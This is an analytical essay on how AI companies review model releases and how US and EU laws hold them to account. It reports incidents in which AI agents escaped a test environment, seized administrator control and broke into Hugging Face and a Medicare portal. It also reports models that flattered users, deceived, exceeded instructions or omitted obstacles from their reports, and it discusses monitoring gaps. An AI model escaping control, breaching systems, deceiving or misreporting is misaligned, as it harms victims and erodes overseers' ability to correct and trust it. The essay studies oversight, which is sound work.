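A review is advisory if the decision-maker can launch the system despite the review's conclusion, and blocking if the launch needs the reviewers' approval. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, while Google DeepMind's governance body formally has a veto. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

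A committee can have a veto for years without using it. The models it reviewed may all have been safe, engineers may have fixed the problems they expected it to object to, or its members may have been unwilling to refuse their own chief executive. An outsider usually can't tell which. An advisory group without a veto can still stop a launch if the chief executive tends to follow its advice.

### Two earlier cases

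A company can get around a veto by not asking for approval. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. In June 2024 Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported claims about the board by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the then unreleased GPT-4. According to Kokotajlo, the board later learned of the tests and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

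Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that they had included results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft's correction confirmed its main point, that the tests had gone ahead without the required approval.

In the other case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests had looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

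In its account the following month, OpenAI said it had been wrong to go ahead with the release. It had not tested specifically for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, so the testers' unease was its only warning. It promised to let such concerns block future launches even when the metrics looked good. That would give testers' concerns more power to stop a release, but OpenAI would still decide when a concern was serious enough.

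Testers also need time to find reasons to object. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* describes how OpenAI shortened its testing before the original launch of GPT-4o in 2024. A company that shortens testing makes objections less likely without having to overrule anyone.

### The warnings at OpenAI in 2026

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during tests, according to the New York Times story carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

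The newspaper saw the emails, so there is good evidence that the exchange took place. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' accounts, which they gave anonymously.

In July, OpenAI's models left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Two OpenAI publications from August 26, a technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show that staff had several chances to stop the tests.

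| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the later incidents |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation |
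| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | They began stopping the evaluations, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents were back on the internet on July 8, one day after the evaluations resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) called the breach serious but its immediate consequences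 limited, and noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times story, includes OpenAI's reply to the newspaper. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company took every safety report seriously, had dedicated channels for raising concerns, and acted promptly when outside researchers reported flaws. Pusateri added that OpenAI recognised it had to improve faster, and that it had slowed some of its research.

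OpenAI's own findings partly support the view that the breach would not have happened if the executives had listened. The company had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, but did not run it on the evaluations in question. OpenAI said that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

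That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident, and a monitor will do well on an attack that its designers have already studied. More monitoring might not have been enough. A tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the people who investigated it found the improvised message board and let the evaluation continue. The two employees were right about the weakness, but nobody can be sure that fixing it would have prevented the attack.

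OpenAI's planned fixes address the missed alarms better than the rejected emails. The company promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a stronger check than anything in OpenAI's release process, because the test stops by default when nobody is sure. It would help an engineer who gets an alert at night more than an employee who warns an executive in advance that the monitoring is inadequate and is told that the schedule matters more.

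OpenAI's framework makes the chief executive, Sam Altman, responsible for release decisions. But employees told the New York Times that many everyday security decisions fell to the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and that Altman was not deeply involved. The person who formally accepts the risk of a launch may therefore know little about the risks that colleagues accepted during testing.

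OpenAI may since have weakened the team best placed to object to a release. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

### Harm before there was a release to review

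Even a perfect veto over releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a launch committee would have had no reason to meet about it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already gone to a limited group of customers in June.

Testing can be more dangerous than ordinary use because testers remove protections to find out what a model can do. The July evaluations ran without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding infrastructure. Leaving those protections on would have made the test safer, but OpenAI would have learned less about the model's underlying ability. The company needed better isolation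 and closer monitoring to make up for the missing safeguards.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, so a company could follow it and still run a dangerous test on a model below that level. Staff would also have to review the test itself before starting it, including who will monitor it, what would make them stop it, and whether they have the authority to stop it.

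In early July, days before the attack, Future of Life Institute reviewers had advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, because the company had indicated that outsiders finished testing only after such use had begun. The advice concerned employees using a model, not isolated tests, but in both cases the review comes after the model has started to act.

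OpenAI and Anthropic both showed that they could stop some of their work, but only after their models had attacked somebody. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, moved staff to safety and security work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped testing its technology on cybersecurity problems after disclosing its own breaches on July 30.

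### When companies held a model back

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

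OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of a review stopping a frontier release. The model was nearly finished and had a launch month, but OpenAI dropped the launch after its tests went badly. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help, so it probably lost something by cancelling. The loss was smaller than it might have been because customers already had other new models to buy. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before.

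The review was the immediate cause, but the July breach may have determined how OpenAI interpreted the results. In August the company had promised to raise its alignment standards and to intervene when models got around limits. GPT-6.1 Astra then failed on much the same kind of behaviour. OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure by September. State attorneys general were asking about the breach, and the White House accord was due to be signed the next day. Nobody outside the company can know whether the same scores would have stopped a launch in May, before the breach.

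Outsiders also can't tell from "the bar" what a model has to achieve. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2, although both of its versions were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. The new models may well have been better than GPT-6.1 Astra overall, but a reader can't check that without knowing which failures OpenAI treats as decisive.

Jackson thought OpenAI deserved credit for the cancellation but objected that a private company should not be making such decisions. Different managers, or the same managers with less money, could have seen the same results and launched.

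Anthropic's own test results are the most likely reason it gave only selected organisations access to Mythos. Earlier in 2026, the company found that Mythos could discover thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in almost every major operating system and browser. Mythos could also write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. The July attacks can't explain the decision, because Anthropic made it before they happened. Limiting a release is also easier for a company than cancelling one, because it can still work with chosen customers while it develops safeguards for everyone else.

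In June, after its own review, Anthropic decided that it had adequate safeguards and released Fable 5 to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended under export-control powers, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Fable 5 was back in use by August.

The institute says that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's latest Sol model. A limited release is therefore weak evidence of a company's caution unless readers know whether the company chose the limit because of its tests or was forced to accept it.

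OpenAI briefly delayed GPT-6 Astra in August, for mixed reasons. Its staff could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities, but they reached that conclusion less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, when a hurried launch would have been very hard to defend.

### Rules that the company can rewrite

A company that wrote its own veto can also remove it. Coverage in July 2026 reported that AI companies had weakened their safety commitments, and the study behind it was the Future of Life Institute's index. It graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas:

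- Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which had published safety frameworks;
- Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which had not.

The institute collected public documents and other evidence up to June 3, and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then assigned grades in the areas they knew best, and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades, and no company received an overall grade above C+.

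The reviewers concluded that four of the five companies with frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. This was the main finding on weakened commitments.

| Company | What the reviewers said had changed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do |
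| OpenAI | It left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour |
| Google DeepMind | It effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework |
| Meta | It backed away from its pause commitments |

This is a count of companies, not individual changes, so it doesn't show how many rules each company loosened or how much the changes mattered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalised companies that let anyone download and inspect their models. These are good reasons to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the finding on pauses, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies.

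The companies' main reason was competition. When Anthropic dropped its firm commitment in February, it argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. OpenAI had made a narrower argument in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

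This argument has some merit. A company that stops alone may lose customers, staff and influence to a less careful rival, and the dangerous model may appear anyway. But every company can make the same argument about the others. Suppose five developers each have an independent 90% chance of keeping a safety rule, and one defection frees the others from it. The chance that all five keep it is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The rule is then much weaker than any single company's promise suggests. Each company also judges for itself whether a competitor has broken the rule.

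Critics had expected this. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that frontier models cost so much to develop that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that interfered with returns. Even well-meaning executives would eventually give in, they argued, so replacing executives would not solve the problem.

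By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made it conditional on several leading companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that everyone could verify. They did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so a company can sincerely support a pause on these terms without ever having to stop.

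A company can loosen a rule just as a model is about to break it, although it may also need to replace a test that is outdated. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that the standard no longer covered some kinds of insider. Anthropic described the change as minor, and it may have been. But an employee who had planned to object that the company fell short of the old standard could no longer have cited it as the rule in force.

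As a protection, a company could apply a looser rule only to models it has not yet begun to test. It could still correct mistakes in its rules, but the people who wanted to launch the current model would gain nothing from the change. If the old rule was unworkable, the company could make an exception and publish its reasons.

### The objections nobody hears about

Most of these cases became public because something went wrong or because the company chose to discuss them. After the models had attacked Hugging Face, The New York Times learned of the OpenAI warnings from emails. Reuters uncovered an earlier incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

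A successful objection usually leaves much less for a reporter to find than a failed one. If a tester asks for another month and the manager agrees, the model comes out in May instead of April, and outsiders never learn that the tester objected.

If overruled objections become public more often than accepted ones, news coverage can badly distort how often companies overrule their reviewers. Suppose reviewers object to 20 launches, and companies accept 15 of the objections and overrule five. If one accepted objection and four overruled ones become public, newspaper readers will see companies overruling their reviewers 80% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

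The public record can also overstate how often reviews stop releases. A company may publicise a cancelled model because the decision makes it look responsible, while an overruled warning that leads to no visible harm stays private. Reviewers who expect to be overruled may not object at all, which leaves no objection to record.

Executives at a leading company put a schedule ahead of a warning about monitoring, and the same company later dropped a model that did badly in its tests. These cases are good evidence that both can happen, but they don't show how often either does.

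Companies could answer that question without revealing many secrets. OpenAI already keeps an internal record of its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Each year it could publish how many times the group asked for a delay, more tests or stronger safeguards, and how many times the chief executive refused. An outside auditor would need to check the numbers against the record, and they would still leave out objections that never reached the group, such as those in the two employees' emails.

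## Who can hold a company to account for its own review, and where nobody can

No American law requires OpenAI to publish how often its chief executive overrules the company's safety advisers. Accountability includes whether anyone could make the company explain such a decision, but companies and governments use the word loosely, often as praise.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defined accountability more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition suits a company just as well.

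A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or a parliament. The consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman who exposes waste, for example, usually has to rely on parliament to put pressure on the people responsible. But Bovens says some consequence must at least be possible, or the actor is only handing over information. METR could question Anthropic and judge its arguments, but nobody had to act on METR's judgement.

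Transparency is therefore not enough to hold a company to account. Anyone can read a published system card, but no reader has the right to have a follow-up question answered.

Responsibility is also different from accountability. An executive can be responsible for a launch because the decision is part of the job, or can behave responsibly by taking the risks seriously. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which people admire in an official, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can call that official to account. OpenAI's chief executive may be very conscientious about accepting the remaining risk of a launch, but that doesn't give anyone else the power to object.

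### Boards, investors, regulators, courts, employees and the public

The board of directors comes closest to Bovens's definition. It can demand an explanation from the chief executive, reverse a launch decision and dismiss the person who made it. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the formal power to dismiss him, but he was back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return.

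Investors can sell their shares, vote against directors or, in the United States, sue over materially false statements in a company's filings. This gives a company good reason to be careful about what it tells them. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. But investors mostly care whether a risk will cost them money, and many would not object to a launch that endangered other people but raised the share price.

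A regulator can ask about the danger a company's systems pose to people who have no dealings with it, but only if a law gives the regulator that job. Courts have stronger powers, because a judge can order executives to hand over emails and testify under oath. But a court acts only when somebody brings a case, usually after the harm has happened.

Employees often know more than any of these forums, but they have little formal power over the executives. If the executives reject their objections, employees can resign or tell somebody else. They contribute to accountability mainly by providing information that boards, regulators and courts would otherwise lack.

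Members of the public can stop using a product or vote for politicians who promise to regulate it. They can rarely question the company themselves, so journalists do it for them. When Reuters asked Meta about internal standards that let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children, Meta had no legal duty to reply, but it removed the passages. Press questioning works when a document leaks and the conduct is shocking, but it would work much less well for a doubtful judgement about a biology test.

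Even a powerful forum has to find out whom to question. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to an organisation's decision that outsiders can't tell who did what. Many organisations solve it by making the person at the top answer for everything, as OpenAI's framework does with release decisions. But OpenAI employees told the New York Times that Altman was not deeply involved in many everyday security decisions. A forum can also avoid the problem by punishing the organisation as a whole, but the shareholders then pay the fine, and the executive who rejected a warning may lose nothing.

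### What the laws require of a company's review

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model.

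A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass harm, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The biggest change from the voluntary system is that a state can seek a fine when a company breaks its own framework. None of the three laws lets an official block a launch because the review was poor.

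*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. The resulting evidence should help lawmakers write better rules later. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the companies' reports.

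SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this criticism, because it provides for officials to receive documents from companies but not for routine inspections.

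The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. A company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it meets the law.

| Law | What it requires of the review | Who sees it | Deadlines | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments at each release | The public sees the framework and release summaries, with redactions; the state emergency office sees summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; internal-use summaries normally every three months | $1 million per violation |
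| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Much the same, plus registration with the state | The public sees much the same; an office in the financial regulator sees the internal-use summaries | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; internal-use summaries as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Much the same, plus registration and a yearly outside audit of compliance | The public and the state see a redacted audit report; the state emergency agency sees the internal-use summaries | Incidents as in New York; audit report published within 30 days of receipt | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
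| EU AI Act and code of practice (duties for general-purpose models since August 2025) | Assess and reduce systemic risks over the model's life; write a detailed report on each model placed on the market | The EU's AI Office sees the detailed report | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest large developer. California legislators reduced a proposed maximum of $10 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that New York cut its penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any after that.

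Suppose, with invented figures, that a company could earn $500 million by breaking one of its rules and launching a month early, and that the state had a one in 10 chance of finding out. The expected fine would be $100,000. Bad publicity might cost the company far more, but then the publicity would be the deterrent rather than the fine. In the EU, a company with annual revenue of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million.

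Much of what the states receive will stay secret, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. Each state will publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These may show how many incidents happened without naming the companies involved.

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators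 inside AI companies.

### High-risk systems that EU providers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act also regulates AI systems for uses it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. For many of these systems, the provider carries out the required assessment itself, and no outside body has to approve the product before it goes on sale. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration that the system conforms, attaches the CE mark and usually registers the system in an EU database.

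Some systems do need an outside check. A face recognition system needs one unless its maker has fully applied official technical standards. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves an independent body. A hospital's chatbot for patients might need outside approval if it counts as a medical device, but the software that sorts the hospital's job applications would not.

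Authorities can still hold providers who assess themselves to account, but only afterwards, by demanding the documents, fining the provider or ordering a system off the market. The EU treats many ordinary products this way, and there may be too few qualified assessors to examine every hiring tool in advance. But this approach depends on somebody noticing the problem. A rejected applicant doesn't see how the software scored everyone else, so even serious discrimination might produce few complaints.

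The EU has also postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27 moved them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Which duties would have applied to the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

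SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which sounds like a good description of an AI agent breaking into a government health system. But the law recognises only four kinds of incident:

- *Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured.* The agent entered a government portal, not OpenAI's store of weights.
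- *A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.* Minor effects are a long way from 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
- *The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.* OpenAI may have lost control of the agent, but there is no sign that anyone was hurt.
- *A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and in doing so shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.* This might have applied if the agent deceived OpenAI outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour. The break-in alone would not have been enough.

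OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the breach in California. According to the Assembly's analysis, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, so legislators partly chose this outcome. They had a reason to keep the definition narrow, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the serious one. But even if a break-in at a national health system has minor effects, a safety regulator should want to study it as a near miss. Singer and colleagues write that California still has work to do, including getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

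Even if the breach had qualified, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 lets officials pass such reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. A separate rule requires a developer to tell an authority with jurisdiction, which could be an Australian one, within 24 hours, but only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

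New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their 72-hour deadline would not have helped. The deadlines also start when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. If OpenAI itself had learned of the breach only in September, the strictest deadline would have started then.

The EU's code fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI signed it in 2025. But this breach might not have counted as serious because its effects were minor, and any report would have gone to EU authorities rather than Australian ones.

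Australia's data-breach rules make the organisation that holds the personal information responsible for reporting a breach. In this case that organisation was the victim, and it couldn't report the break-in because it didn't know about it.

A simple rule would have covered the case by requiring developers to tell any organisation whose systems their models had entered without permission, say within 72 hours of finding out. Nobody would then have had to decide whether the breach was a catastrophe. Companies might object that their first findings are often wrong and that a notice invites a lawsuit, but they can correct a mistaken notice, and the victim most needs the warning before the weakness is fixed.

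### Models used only inside the company

Most product law assumes that a company develops something, tests it and then sells it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how far laws based on this assumption fail to cover models that a company uses itself. Such models often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions and with access to the company's code and computers. Outsiders also lack the user complaints and independent tests that would follow a public release.

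California and New York do cover internal use, but less fully. Both states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it only uses internally. Its framework must explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively", so it's unclear whether the requirement would apply to a model that writes a tenth of a company's code.

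It is also uncertain how far EU rules cover models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper think that most such models would fall under the AI Act, because it covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But the code requires the detailed model report only when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the regulator mainly receives a general description of the company's procedures.

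Under the state laws' normal three-month reporting schedule, a company could use a new model internally and then announce it before the next summary was due. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced the model. California also lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, whereas New York's office must agree to any alternative.

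Internal models can also change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then keeps training and connecting to new tools throughout February. The company decides which changes are big enough to report. If 60 daily changes each raised the model's score on some dangerous task by 0.5%, none would look important alone, but together they would raise it by about 35%.

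There is a good case against regulating internal use as strictly as a release. Researchers find many dangers by experimenting with unfinished models, and a company that needed permission for each experiment would find fewer of them. Delaney and colleagues propose a lighter arrangement, in which a developer writes a new risk report whenever it puts a substantially more capable or riskier model to internal use. The report would consider two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals one, and ask the same questions about each:

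- *Means.* Could the model or the employee cause serious harm? Evidence would include tests of dangerous abilities and of how much the model adds to what an employee could do with public models.
- *Motive.* Is there any sign that they would? For a model, this means records of past misbehaviour and tests that tempt it to break rules. For employees, it means security vetting and records of violations.
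- *Opportunity.* What could they reach, and who would notice? This covers permissions, monitoring and the number of people with each level of access.

The company would send the details about employees to regulators in confidence, because a published list of weak points would help a thief. The proposal is only guidance, but the RAISE Act lets New York's office consider further reporting requirements, so the office could adopt parts of the proposal. The proposal might still not have covered the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because the prototype was being tested and not yet doing work for OpenAI's staff.

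### Thresholds that companies choose

The state laws require a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses but let it choose them. Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no minimum standard for a company's plan. The EU code similarly lets signatories define their own levels of systemic risk and decide which risks are acceptable.

Because the states can seek fines from a company that breaks its framework, a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one. An attorney general could check whether xAI met its numerical limit on restricted queries, but would find it far harder to prove that OpenAI's safeguards did not "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Laws meant to make companies keep their promises therefore also give them a reason to remove numerical limits from their frameworks.

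A company can also change its framework. All three state laws require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The laws appear to allow a company to loosen a threshold on March 1, release a model on March 10 and tell the public about the change on March 31. Requiring companies to publish the change before the next release would close this gap and add little work.

It's harder to say who should set the thresholds instead. If legislators had written tests into law in 2023, they would probably have chosen ones that today's models pass easily, and companies might still be running them. A company at least has the staff to notice when a test no longer works. This is a strong argument for letting companies propose thresholds, but a regulator could still have the power to reject any that are too weak.

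### Regulators who see a summary

California, New York and Illinois require only summaries of a company's assessments of internal risk. Kwon and Casper argue that officials have to accept these summaries at face value because they have no independent way to check them.

Even a full report can leave the wrong impression. METR, for example, concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated how much the company's research had accelerated. The state laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they excuse those made reasonably and in good faith. To bring a case, an attorney general would also need some reason to suspect that the summary was misleading.

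The states have reasons not to demand all of a company's evidence. A small office may have nobody who can interpret the raw results of a biology test, and a government archive of such results would attract spies and thieves. Officials could avoid creating an archive by reading the evidence on the company's premises. New York and Illinois will charge developers for the cost of running the states' oversight systems, so their agencies should be able to hire or borrow some experts.

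The EU's AI Office can demand further documents. Kwon and Casper caution that such a power is useful only to a regulator who knows what to ask for. New York officials will learn from the state's register which companies to ask, but not which models those companies use internally. US federal testers may see more when a company voluntarily submits a model before release, though the government has not published the framework for that testing.

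### Audits without defined auditors

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the main conditions: the auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

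This is considerably more than the White House accord requires, but Illinois does not license these auditors or name a body that could accredit them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill from before the governor signed it, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but nobody has agreed on any for deciding whether an AI company has followed its biology rules.

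The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. In Gujarat, technical staff repeated auditors' checks. Illinois would struggle to do the same, because the earlier text gives the state only a redacted copy of the audit report, even on request. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the company may restrict copying and note-taking.

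The audit also measures compliance with the company's own framework, so a company with weak thresholds could receive a clean report. That report would still have some value because the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework.

Illinois had a good reason not to define the profession too tightly, since requiring a licence from the start might have shut out small testing groups such as SecureBio. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the field has about a year and a half from the law's passage to develop expertise. Illinois could use that time to publish examples of acceptable audits and of conflicts of interest that would disqualify a firm.

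### Who is liable when a model does harm

A person or company harmed after a poor review will usually have to rely on general law. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that compared the three state laws, New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts. California does not expressly bar them, but only its attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties. New York's act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm (New York State Senate, 2026).

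The usual alternative is to sue for negligence, which requires showing that the developer owed the person suing a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their loss. Each of these can be difficult to prove with an AI model. The victim may never have been a customer, no court has settled what a reasonable pre-deployment review looks like, and a user may have given the instruction that led to the harm.

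A lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach could begin to answer some of these questions. The facts are unusually favourable for a negligence claim. OpenAI was running the test itself, with no outside user giving the instructions, and it had warnings beforehand from two employees and its own security tool. A claim under computer-crime law might be harder, because those laws mostly cover deliberate break-ins and OpenAI did not set out to attack anyone.

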